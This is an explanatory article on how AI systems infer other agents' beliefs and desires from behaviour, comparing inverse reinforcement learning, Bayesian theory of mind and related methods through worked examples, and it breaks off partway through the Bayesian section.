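# How AI systems learn to infer other minds: inverse reinforcement learning, Bayesian, meta-learning and neural methods compared

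## The problem of inferring a mind from behaviour

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do. People do this all the time. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who walks to the fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it. Anyone watching supposes that this person is hungry and wants something to eat. Several branches of machine learning try to give software the same ability. A program receives a record of behaviour, such as a path across a room, and has to infer the mental states behind it. The program is the observer, and the agent is the person, animal, robot or other program whose mind it infers.

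Inferring mental states from behaviour has practical uses. The 2022 review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning* gives the example of self-driving cars, which will need to infer the mental states of drivers and pedestrians to predict what they will do. The inference is difficult because mental states cannot be observed directly, and quite different minds can produce the same behaviour.

### Where the term comes from, and the Sally-Anne test

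Premack and Woodruff (1978) coined the term "theory of mind" while asking whether chimpanzees have one. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and because assuming them makes it possible to predict what others will do. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that were overhead, outside the cage, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. They paused each tape in its last seconds and offered her two photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

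Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that Sarah understood what the actor wanted and assumed he knew how to get it. But they admitted that the experiment could not rule out that she had just picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence, since she had spent her life climbing on things and reaching for them.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators also noticed that an observer can predict what someone will do without considering that person's beliefs. Bloom and German (2000) give an example in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*. Suppose A knows that the chocolate is in the basket and sees B searching for food. A can predict that B will look in the basket just from knowing where the chocolate is, without any idea of what B believes. A prediction based on B's beliefs differs from one based on the state of the world only when B is wrong about something.

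The Sally-Anne test checks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised a false-belief task for children in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it in 1985 into the version that became standard. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back, and also asks where it is now and where it was at the start, to check that the child has followed the story. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief says she will look in the basket, while a child who considers only where the marble really is says the box. Leslie (1994) reports that children get this right by about the age of four.

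Bloom and German think psychologists rely too heavily on the false-belief test. A child can fail it for reasons unrelated to understanding minds, because it also requires following a story, remembering two locations and suppressing a tempting wrong answer. Three-year-olds also fail a version that involves an outdated photograph instead of a false belief. Children show some grasp of other minds well before they pass the test. In one experiment, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf named it and pointed to it more often if their parent had been out of the room when it was put there. Bloom and German conclude that researchers can infer little from a child failing the test, though a pass is informative.

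### Predicting what an agent does and saying why

A machine's success on a test is not so informative either. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) compares the Sally-Anne test with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection and, if it recognises itself, touches its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass the mirror test by raising its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view, without the robot recognising itself.

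Something similar can happen with false beliefs, even without anyone cheating. *Planning with Theory of Mind* (Ho, Saxe and Cushman, 2022) gives the example of Harold, who likes to buy lunch from a Lebanese food truck. He saw the truck in the north lot this morning, but it has since moved to the south lot. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north by reasoning from what he saw to what he believes, and then to what he will do. But she could also have learned a rule from watching him: when Harold wants Lebanese food, he goes to the last place he saw the truck. The rule gives the right answer without specifying how Harold's mental states cause his actions.

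The rule stops working in two situations. The first is when Harold meets something new. Grace may know from experience how he reacts to an empty parking lot, but not how he would react to finding a gorilla there. The second is when Grace wants to change what Harold does. Suppose he uses the south door of the building only on days when the truck is in the south lot. The door then predicts his destination very well. But if he doesn't know the truck is there today, sending him through the south door won't help, because he would turn north once outside. Suggesting that he look out of the south window would work, because he would see the truck and his belief would change. To find that suggestion, Grace needs a model of what causes Harold's actions, not just a list of what tends to accompany them.

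Predicting behaviour means inferring the next action from past behaviour, whereas attributing mental states means inferring the beliefs and desires that caused the behaviour. Hu and colleagues add that even a machine whose attributions match people's may reach them by a different computation, much as a lookup table can return correct products without multiplying. Researchers who disagree about whether a language model "has" theory of mind often disagree about whether the term means predicting behaviour, attributing mental states, or attributing them by the same computation people use.

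Prediction and attribution also need different tests. Researchers can check a prediction against the agent's next action. They can check an attribution directly only when the agent is a simulation whose programmer knows its actual goals and beliefs, so they often compare a program's attributions with those of human observers, who may be wrong.

Predicting behaviour can be useful even without inferring the mind behind it. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) describes Maia, a chess program trained on human games. In positions with several sensible moves, Maia predicts a person's next move about half the time, with no representation of what the player is thinking. People also rely on scripts and habits for much of the day. Even Premack and Woodruff accepted learned associations in familiar situations and objected only to the idea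 that associations are enough everywhere.

Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, argues that attributing mental states is useful in rare situations, where a method that extrapolates from patterns has no relevant patterns to use. Cuzzolin also asks why a theory of minds learned from experience should hold where the observer has little experience. The theory might hold there, Cuzzolin answers, if it is innate or if someone supplies it as prior knowledge. Much of the disagreement between proponents of the different methods is about how much of that theory a designer should supply.

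### Belief, desire, goal and intention

A theory of minds needs to distinguish desires, beliefs, goals and intentions. Suppose Nadia would enjoy a swim tonight, and would enjoy the new film slightly less. Her desires are how much she values each of these outcomes. Her beliefs are her picture of how the world is, which can be wrong. She thinks the pool closes at nine, but today it closes at eight. Her goal is the outcome she is now pursuing, the swim. Her intention is the plan she settled on yesterday, which was to pack her bag in the morning and take the number 4 bus to the pool straight from work.

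Unlike her desires, her intention settles what she will do that evening. When a colleague offers her a cinema ticket at five o'clock, she says no without weighing the two evenings against each other again, though she would reconsider if she heard that the pool was shut. An onlooker sees only a woman with a bag getting on a bus.

Philosophers have disputed whether intention deserves its own place on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Donald Davidson held in an early paper that talk of the intention with which someone acts redescribes the action in terms of a favourable attitude and a belief, and refers to no separate state of the agent. Michael Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), called it a mistake to reduce intention to desires and beliefs. "We are planning creatures," he wrote, who often settle on plans well in advance. The dispute matters for machines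 because most of the learning methods have a clear place for beliefs and desires but no obvious place for a plan like Nadia's.

### The same ideas in symbols

A reward function, R, represents an agent's desires by assigning positive numbers to what it wants and negative numbers to what it wants to avoid. A policy, π(a | s), describes the agent's behaviour as the probability that it takes action a in situation s.

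A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. Together, these parts determine Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards.

An agent in an MDP sees the whole state, so it is never wrong about where the marble is. Modelling Sally requires a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought this model into artificial intelligence from operations research. In a POMDP, the agent receives only observations, which depend on the state without fully revealing it, and it keeps a belief b(s), a probability for each possible state.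 When Anne moves the marble, the state changes, but Sally observes nothing, so she still assigns nearly all the probability to the basket.

The observer has a belief as well, about the agent. Bayes' rule gives the way to revise it. If m is a possible mental state and a is the action the observer has just seen, then

P(m | a) = P(a | m) × P(m) / P(a)

The probability of a mental state after seeing an action is how plausible the state was beforehand, multiplied by how likely it would have made the action, and rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one. If there are two candidates that start out equally plausible, and one makes the action three times as likely as the other does, the one that makes it more likely ends up with a probability of three quarters.

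That leaves P(a | m), the link from mind to action. The usual choice is softmax rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the agent, and Q depends on the mental state in question. Better actions are likelier, but mistakes happen. The constant β (beta) sets how often. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at a very large β it almost always takes the best action. With β = 0.5 and two options, an agent takes the better one about 73% of the time if it is better by 2 points, and about 88% of the time if it is better by 4. The observer needs this slack. If it assumed perfect choice, a single slip by the agent would reduce the probability of the correct mental state to zero for good.

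### Tea or coffee

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed people scenes in which a hungry student looks for lunch. In one scene, he walks past the Korean food truck, goes round a building to see what is parked behind it, finds the Lebanese truck and returns to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

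A smaller example of the same kind is easier to calculate with. An agent wants a drink. It can see coffee, and there may be tea in a room it can't see into.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Distance to the coffee | 2 steps |
| Distance to the room that may hold tea | 5 steps |
| Cost of each step | 1 |
| Worth of the favourite drink | 10 |
| Worth of the other drink | 4 |
| Agent's probability that the tea is there | 0.9 or 0.1 |
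| Worth of arriving and finding no tea | 0 |
| β | 0.5 |

If the agent finds the room empty, its five steps still count against it, and the scene ends there, so it cannot go back for coffee. The observer knows the layout and the numbers, but sees only which way the agent walks. It does not know which drink the agent prefers or how confident the agent is that the tea is there. This leaves four possible minds: a tea lover or a coffee lover, each either fairly sure of the tea or doubtful.

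An agent that walks towards the coffee may prefer coffee, or may prefer tea but doubt that there is any. The difference may not matter for a program that only has to predict which way such agents go, but it matters for a host who wants to please the guest. If the host puts a pot of tea next to the coffee, the coffee lover will probably stay with coffee, while the tea lover will probably switch.

### What each kind of method brings to the scene

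Four families of methods for interpreting this scene differ in what the designer must specify before seeing any data, what the data then determine, and what the observer ends up with.

| Family | The designer writes | The data determine | The observer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | The states, the actions and their effects, and an assumption that the agent chooses fairly well | The reward function | A number for how much the agent values each outcome |
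| Bayesian theory of mind | A whole model of an agent that perceives, believes, desires and plans, with starting probabilities for its mental states | Very little in advance, sometimes only β; each new action then shifts the probabilities | Probabilities for beliefs and desires together |
| Neural networks, with or without meta-learning (training on many agents so that a few observations of a new one suffice) | The shape of the network and the target it trains on | All the network's internal weights | Predicted actions, and often an embedding: a vector of numbers with no built-in meanings |
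| Methods built on language models | A prompt, and in some systems a planner or a Bayesian calculation around the model | The model's weights, mostly from text that has nothing to do with this agent | Statements about mental states in ordinary words, or hypotheses for another program to test |

The methods in the table differ in how much their designers assume about the agent and how much they learn from data. A method with more built-in assumptions has less to learn, so it can work from few observations. But if those assumptions are wrong, more data of the same kind may only make the observer more confident in a wrong answer. Mao and colleagues raise this worry about inverse reinforcement learning, arguing that existing frameworks don't properly account for people's limited information, mental capacity and time. A neural network might learn the effects of these limits from recorded behaviour,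 but it would need a lot of data. One way to compare the methods is therefore by how much data they need, and of what kind.

The methods also differ in interpretability, meaning whether a person can read and correct what the observer has inferred. In an explicit model of the tea scene, someone who knows that the agent has just heard about a tea shortage can lower the agent's estimated probability that tea is available from 0.9 to 0.1 without changing its preferences in drinks. An embedding has no number labelled as that belief, so a person can't correct it this way.

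The last basis for comparison is how well a method captures intention in the sense used in symbolic AI, where belief-desire-intention (BDI) models treat an intention as a commitment, separate from any desire. Nadia's plan for the evening was such a commitment. A reward function represents how much she likes swimming, and an action prediction specifies that she will take the bus, but neither captures the fact that she has stopped considering the film.

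## Inferring what an agent wants: inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. In IRL, the observer has a record of what the agent did, which researchers call demonstrations. The observer also knows the states of the agent's world, the available actions and where each action leads, but not the rewards.

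Most IRL methods find the rewards by repeated guessing. The observer guesses a reward function, works out how an agent with those rewards would behave, compares that with the demonstrations and adjusts the guess. Suppose a person in the tea and coffee scene knows there is tea in the far room, and over ten days takes coffee seven times and tea three times. The observer might start by guessing that the person values the two drinks equally. Coffee is then better by 3 points, because it saves three steps, and with β at 0.5 the softmax rule predicts coffee on 82% of days. The person drank less coffee than that, so the observer raises the value of tea relative to coffee. The prediction falls to the observed 70% when tea is worth about 1.3 points more than coffee. The observer concludes that this person prefers tea, but usually drinks coffee because it is closer.

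A program that only copied the person's habits would miss this. If the host moved the tea next to the coffee, it would still predict coffee on 70% of days, while the IRL observer would predict tea on about two days in three. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) say one reason to infer rewards is that the observer can use the same reward function to work out new behaviour when the environment changes.

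### Ng and Russell's formulation

The first IRL algorithms came from Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their simplest case, the observer knows what the agent does in every state and assumes that it always picks the best action. A reward function R explains the behaviour if no other action would have been better anywhere. Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning as the Algorithmic Basis for Theory of Mind*, write out the condition, which in slightly simpler notation is

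(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a

P₁ is a matrix, or table, of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's own choices, and Pₐ is the corresponding matrix for the alternative action. I is the identity matrix, and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps making the same choices. So the condition requires the agent's own action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as the alternative would.

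A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because it makes all actions equally good. Many other reward functions meet it too. Ng and Russell choose among them using criteria they call heuristics. They add up how much better the agent's action is than the next best one in each state, subtract a penalty for large rewards, and look for the reward function that maximises the result. The sum favours reward functions that make the agent's choices clearly right, and the penalty favours those that put rewards in only a few states. Linear programming can solve this quickly. But someone who slightly prefers coffee can make all the same choices as someone who can't stand tea, so behaviour alone gives no reason to choose the larger gap.

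When the observer has only some recorded paths instead of the agent's full policy, the method repeats two steps. The observer finds the best policy for the current guess at the rewards, then looks for rewards under which the recorded paths do better than every policy found so far.

### Maximum entropy

Real demonstrations include detours and mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward function that makes them optimal. One solution is to compare average features of the agent's paths instead of judging each choice. The designer describes every state by features, such as a road's speed limit, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) used this idea to train a program that performs nearly as well as an expert even if it never recovers the expert's reward function. If the program's paths have the same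 average feature totals as the expert's, they earn the same average reward whatever the weights are. Matching these totals is enough to imitate the expert, but inferring what the expert wants still requires finding the weights.

Many ways of behaving produce the same totals. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the distribution over paths that is as even as possible while still matching the totals. When actions have certain outcomes, this gives a path ζ the probability

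P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where f(ζ) lists the path's feature totals, θ holds the weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. The observer then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. The slope of the log-likelihood L(θ) shows which way to adjust them:

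∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ D(s) f(s)

Here f̃ is the average feature total in the demonstrations, and D(s) is the predicted number of times the agent visits state s under the current weights. If drivers average 12 miles of motorway per trip and the model predicts 9, the weight on motorways goes up. The adjustment stops when the totals match. The coffee example followed the same rule, with an observed 70% and a predicted 82%.

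Ziebart and colleagues compute D(s), the expected number of visits to each state, without listing every path, which would take far too long. They first work backwards from the ends of the paths, summing for each state the exponentiated rewards of all the ways a path could continue. These sums give the probability of each action, which they then use in a forward pass from the starting state to calculate the expected visits.

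"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2008) tested its method on GPS records from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The method used 22 features describing road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. Given only the start and destination of a new trip, the model's most likely route matched 79% of the distance actually driven, compared with 72% for a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route. It matched at least 90% of the route on 53% of trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. The learned preferences improved the predictions, but most of the accuracy came from knowing the destination and assuming an efficient route.

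### Keeping several explanations open

Ramachandran and Amir don't select a single reward function. They give every candidate a probability and update it with Bayes' rule:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × Π P(aᵢ | sᵢ, R)

The product runs over the observed choices, and each factor is the softmax probability of action aᵢ in state sᵢ for an agent with reward function R. The designer uses the prior P(R) to state what agents usually want. It can be uniform or favour reward functions with a few valuable states and many worthless ones, which suits an agent heading for a goal. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's answer is the most probable reward function under one such prior, the Laplacian, when the agent's policy is optimal and fully known. Ng and Russell's heuristic for breaking ties therefore amounts to an assumption that agents care about few things.

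The tea and coffee scene has only two candidates, so the calculation fits in a small table. The agent walks to the coffee, and the observer assumes the agent knows there is tea in the far room.

| | Agent prefers coffee | Agent prefers tea |
|---|---|---|
| Value of walking to the coffee | 10 − 2 = 8 | 4 − 2 = 2 |
| Value of walking to the tea | 4 − 5 = −1 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Both values times β | 4 and −0.5 | 1 and 2.5 |
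| Probability of walking to the coffee | e⁴ / (e⁴ + e^−0.5) = 0.989 | e¹ / (e¹ + e^2.5) = 0.182 |

With an even prior, the probability that the agent prefers coffee is

0.5 × 0.989 / (0.5 × 0.989 + 0.5 × 0.182) = 0.84

The other 0.16 is the probability that the agent prefers tea but took the nearer drink anyway. If the agent had walked to the far room, the observer would have been 99% sure that it preferred tea, because a coffee lover would hardly ever walk that far for a drink it likes less.

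An observer can't list every possible reward function when there are hundreds of states. Ramachandran and Amir's program instead takes a random walk through the possible reward functions, changing the rewards slightly at each step and spending more time on the more probable functions. Its estimate is the average of the functions it visits. They tested it on randomly generated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, with simulated agents that had not quite finished learning or looked only a limited number of steps ahead. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards than those from Ng and Russell's method.

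The Bayesian and maximum-entropy methods can assign different probabilities to the same behavior under the same rewards. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of a driver with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch. Their model assigns each route a probability of one third. A model that applies softmax to each action, as Ramachandran and Amir's does, assigns one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others. In the second model, the layout of the junctions affects the inference, although it has nothing to do with what the driver wants.

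### The same equations in economics

Economists had been fitting a very similar model since the 1980s, under the name dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the match in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the economists' version, the agent values an action at Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) stands for whatever matters to the agent but the observer can't see. The agent always takes the action with the highest sum. If the ε terms are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, with scale σ, the observed choices fit the softmax rule with β = 1/σ. The value of reaching a state also takes the same form in both fields, σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ), which is a smoothed version of the value of the best action. The closest match is with a version of maximum-entropy IRL that Ziebart and others published in 2010. The 2008 method handles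 chance outcomes only approximately, and can make an agent look fonder of risk than it is.

The accounts explain the randomness differently. In the table above, a tea lover walks to the coffee 18% of the time. Ramachandran and Amir would call this an error in choosing. Maximum-entropy IRL builds the randomness into the agent's policy. An economist would say that on those days the agent had a good reason that the observer couldn't see, such as being in a hurry. The probabilities are the same in this one-step scene, so an observer can't tell which account is right by watching the agent walk to the coffee. But the difference matters to a host deciding whether to offer the tea again today, because the offer would help an agent who had chosen by mistake but not one who was in a hurry.

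Economists mostly infer rewards to predict what people would do under conditions nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a model of Danish car owners, fitted while taxes on new cars were very high. Economists used the model to simulate lower car taxes combined with higher fuel taxes, and found that the change could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. A model of past behaviour alone could not have supported this prediction, because Denmark's car tax had varied too little.

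### The cost of planning inside the loop

The search may try thousands of reward functions, and for each one the observer has to solve a planning problem to work out what an agent with those rewards would do. Policy iteration, a common way to solve it, takes a number of operations per round that grows with the cube of the number of states. A robot arm with six joints, each with ten possible positions, has a million states, so a single round would take on the order of 10^18 operations.

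Several methods save computation by reusing earlier results. A small change in rewards usually leaves the best policy nearly or exactly the same, so Ramachandran and Amir's random walk starts each new plan from the previous one. In economics, Hotz and Miller (1993) found a way to do most of the planning in advance. They estimate the agent's choice probabilities directly from the data. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, they can then compute the long-run total of each feature once and reuse it for every set of weights, but errors in the estimated choice probabilities carry over into the inferred rewards.

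Large problems with continuous movement needed further shortcuts. Rawat and Rust describe guided cost learning, which represents the reward with a neural network, improves the policy by only a few steps between reward updates, and corrects for the policy not yet being the best one. Adversarial methods use a contest between two networks. In generative adversarial imitation learning, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, one network learns to tell the agent's recorded actions from those the second network produces, while the second learns to make its actions harder to tell apart from the agent's. Both methods need only samples of what happened, not a formula for how the world works. But in the adversarial method, what the first network learns depends on the world it trained in, so it is a poor guide to what the agent would want elsewhere.

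Adversarial IRL, from Fu, Luo and Levine (2018), tries to separate the reward from the effects of the world by giving the first network a fixed structure:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The part g is meant to capture the reward, while h captures how promising each state is for what comes later. In one test, a simulated four-legged creature had two legs disabled after training. The earlier imitation method failed completely, while the reward from adversarial IRL let the creature learn a new way to crawl. The proof that g is the true reward, up to a constant, holds only if the same action in the same state always has the same outcome and the reward depends on the state alone. A person who dislikes walking, like the agent in the tea scene, violates the second condition because their reward also depends on their actions.

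Other recent methods are model-free in a different way. They fit the long-run values directly to the recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, without estimating the probability of each outcome. This avoids a lot of computation, but Rawat and Rust point out that it also assumes the agent expected the outcomes that really tended to follow. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and it fails when the agent has false beliefs.

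### Is theory of mind inverse reinforcement learning?

Jara-Ettinger (2019), in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning*, argues that IRL can serve as a formal account of how people understand each other. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People make sense of others by assuming that they act to gain rewards and avoid costs.
2. A reinforcement learning program that plans works in a similar way. It combines a model of the world with a reward function and produces a policy that gains as much reward for as little cost as possible.
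3. Such a program can therefore stand in for a person's idea of another mind. The world model corresponds to beliefs, the reward function to desires and the policy to intentions, and running the program forwards predicts what the other person will do.
4. Inferring mental states from behaviour then means running the program backwards, to find the world model and rewards that would have produced the actions. This is IRL.

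Jara-Ettinger supports the first premise with experiments in which even children use this assumption to infer what others prefer and know. For the conclusion, Jara-Ettinger cites Bayesian models whose inferences about goals, beliefs, desires and helpfulness in simple two-dimensional displays resemble people's. This is decent evidence that the models give the right answers in such scenes, but weaker evidence about how people reach theirs.

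The third premise is the weakest, and many of the objections to it come from Jara-Ettinger's own paper. Researchers disagree about what a reward function corresponds to. Different papers have interpreted it as goals, as desires and as intentions in a particular context. Desires also have a structure that a number for each state doesn't capture. For example, someone may like coffee with sugar but neither alone, or want coffee only after eating. A probability for every possible state of the world is also a strange way to represent a belief. An observer who sees Sally sip from a cup and spit out old wine infers that she didn't know about the wine, without considering whether she knows the speed of sound. Jara-Ettinger suggests that people assume others share most of their beliefs, and keep track only of the differences that matter.

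Jara-Ettinger also doubts that a single model of decision-making fits everyone. People forget things, get impatient and overlook solutions that seem obvious afterwards, and two people with the same beliefs and desires may reasonably act differently. An observer therefore has to learn how each person thinks as well as what they want.

A further objection is that Jara-Ettinger's conclusion uses "IRL" to mean inferring both the world model and the rewards, while the standard methods infer only the rewards. They take the workings of the world as given and assume that the agent knows them too. If Sally walked to the basket while the marble was in the box, an observer using these methods would conclude that she wanted something else at the basket or had made a slip, because it could not infer that she thought the marble was in the basket.

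The same assumption produced the figure of 0.84. Suppose the agent actually prefers tea but gives it only a 0.1 chance of being in the far room. Walking there is then worth 0.1 × 10 − 5 = −4 to the agent and the coffee is worth 2, so it takes the coffee about 95% of the time. Each day it does so without finding out about the tea, the observer becomes more confident in the wrong preference, and after three such days the observer's probability that the agent prefers coffee has risen from 0.84 to 0.99.

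### Inferring mistaken beliefs as well

One could reply that IRL can drop this assumption. Ruiz-Serra and Harré divide the relevant beliefs into those about what actions do and those about which state the world is in, and researchers have extended IRL to both.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) deals with people's wrong beliefs about what their actions do. Its example is a person steering something unfamiliar, whose actions look clumsy but would be nearly right if the controls worked as the person expects. The method starts with the person's actions in tasks whose rewards are already known, and searches for the rules of motion under which those actions would have been close to the best. It uses the same softmax equations as maximum-entropy IRL but solves for the rules instead of the rewards. It can then use these rules to infer what the person wants in a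 new task.

Reddy and colleagues use several tasks with different targets, because with only one task the program could explain any action by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the target. In some experiments they also assume that the person expects only outcomes that some available action could really produce. In a simulated grid world where the agent had badly wrong beliefs about its controls, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards, while IRL with the inferred beliefs learned them accurately. Learning beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

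In another experiment, 12 people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The program inferred that their actions would have made more sense if the game ran more slowly. From each key press, it then worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Nobody knows what the players believed about the game, so the evidence for the inferred beliefs is that acting on them helped. The belief model was also small, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks.

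Economists also fix the rewards when they want to infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe work by Anderson and colleagues (2025) on professional tennis players, who can safely be assumed to want to win. This assumption let the economists infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances, and they attribute the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs.

Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, model the agent as a POMDP planner and try to infer its rewards and beliefs together, including beliefs that change from moment to moment. Their simulated animal moves between two boxes where food appears and disappears. A coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside, and pressing a button to open the box carries a penalty. The animal plans sensibly but is wrong about how quickly the food comes and goes.

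The program is given the lights, the food the animal gets and what it does, but not its beliefs. It starts with a guess at the animal's assumptions and costs, and uses it to estimate what the animal believed at each moment. It then adjusts the assumptions and costs to make the observed actions more likely, and repeats both steps until the fit stops improving, a procedure called expectation maximisation. The program recovered the animal's assumptions and costs fairly well from 5,000 time steps, and its estimates of the changing beliefs correlated strongly with the real ones. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019), a follow-up, extends the approach to worlds with continuous movement.

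The test was favourable because the simulated animal planned exactly as the program assumed, and the program was given the task's structure and everything the animal had seen. Even so, the program overestimated how optimistic the animal was about food, and compensated by overestimating how much it disliked pressing the button. When Wu and colleagues gave a second simulated animal these slightly wrong beliefs and dislikes, it pressed, travelled and waited about as often as the original.

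## Inferring beliefs and desires together: Bayesian theory of mind

Inverse Rational Control inferred an animal's beliefs and rewards together, but it needed 5,000 steps of behaviour. People can often infer someone's beliefs and desires after watching them walk for a few seconds. Bayesian theory of mind (BToM) tries to match this ability by giving the observer a complete model of an agent from the start. The observer considers many combinations of beliefs and desires, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each one is given the agent's actions. Researchers call this inverse planning because it works backwards from actions to the beliefs and desires that produced them.

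### Starting with goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested the idea with the agent's goal as the only unknown:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

Their agent was a dot moving through a simple maze towards one of three marked objects. Each step carried a penalty proportional to its length, standing still carried the same penalty as a step, and the penalties stopped when the dot reached its goal. A dot that planned well would therefore take the shortest path, but the softmax rule allowed for detours. In the model, the dot could see the whole maze, so its beliefs were always true.

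In some mazes, a wall stood between the dot and two of the objects, A at the top right and B at the bottom right. When the wall was solid, people who saw the dot go round the top of it thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal. When the wall had a gap in the middle, people who saw the same path thought B was much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. The model made the same inference, since it compares the path the dot took with the paths the dot could have taken.

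Baker and colleagues compared three assumptions about goals with the simple rule that the agent probably wants whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each method's answers and people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Judging the goal so far (16 people) | Judging the goal at an earlier moment (16 people) | Predicting a path from a new starting point (23 people) |
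|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The last-move rule | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-move rule did nearly as well as the best planner in the first task. An agent on a direct path is always moving towards its goal, so on most trials all the methods gave similar answers. They differed when the last few steps fitted two goals equally well but the earlier path favoured one. The rule did much worse in the third task, where people saw an agent make the same detour from several starting points and expected it to do so again from a new one.

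No single assumption about goals was best throughout. People seem to switch between them, and the model doesn't explain how they choose.

### Adding perception and belief

Eight years later, Baker and colleagues allowed for false beliefs by replacing the MDP with a POMDP. In a single step, the agent starts with a belief B₀, receives a percept P from its surroundings, updates its belief to B₁ and takes an action A. Its desires are D, and S is the situation, meaning the state of the world and the agent's place in it. The observer calculates

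Pr(B, D, P, S | A) ∝ Pr(A | B₁, D) × Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) × Pr(P | S) × Pr(B₀, D, S)

where B stands for both beliefs, before and after. The four factors on the right describe different parts of the agent:

- Pr(A | B₁, D) is planning. The agent works out the expected value of each action from its current belief and its desires, less a small cost for every step, and picks by the softmax rule.
- Pr(B₁ | P, B₀) is belief updating. The agent applies Bayes' rule to its own belief, so a parking space it can see into stops being uncertain.
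- Pr(P | S) is perception. The agent sees everything in a direct line from where it stands, in all directions, and nothing behind a wall.
- Pr(B₀, D, S) is the prior, or what the observer thinks before the agent moves. In the food-truck model, the starting beliefs and the values of the trucks each come from a coarse grid of possibilities, all about equally likely.

The food-truck student from the first section shows how these factors work together. Walking past the Korean truck takes extra steps, so it makes sense only if he would prefer another truck and thinks it may be behind the building. When he sees the Lebanese truck there, his belief changes and he turns back. The model can then infer, without a hand-written rule about what turning back means, that he likes Korean food better than Lebanese and was hoping for the Mexican truck.

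For a longer path, the observer repeats the calculation at every step. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) writes out a version for an agent with a single goal g:

P(g, b₀…b_T | a₁…a_T) ∝ Σ P(g) P(s₀) P(b₀ | s₀) Π P(a_t | b_{t−1}, g) P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_t) P(b_t | s_t)

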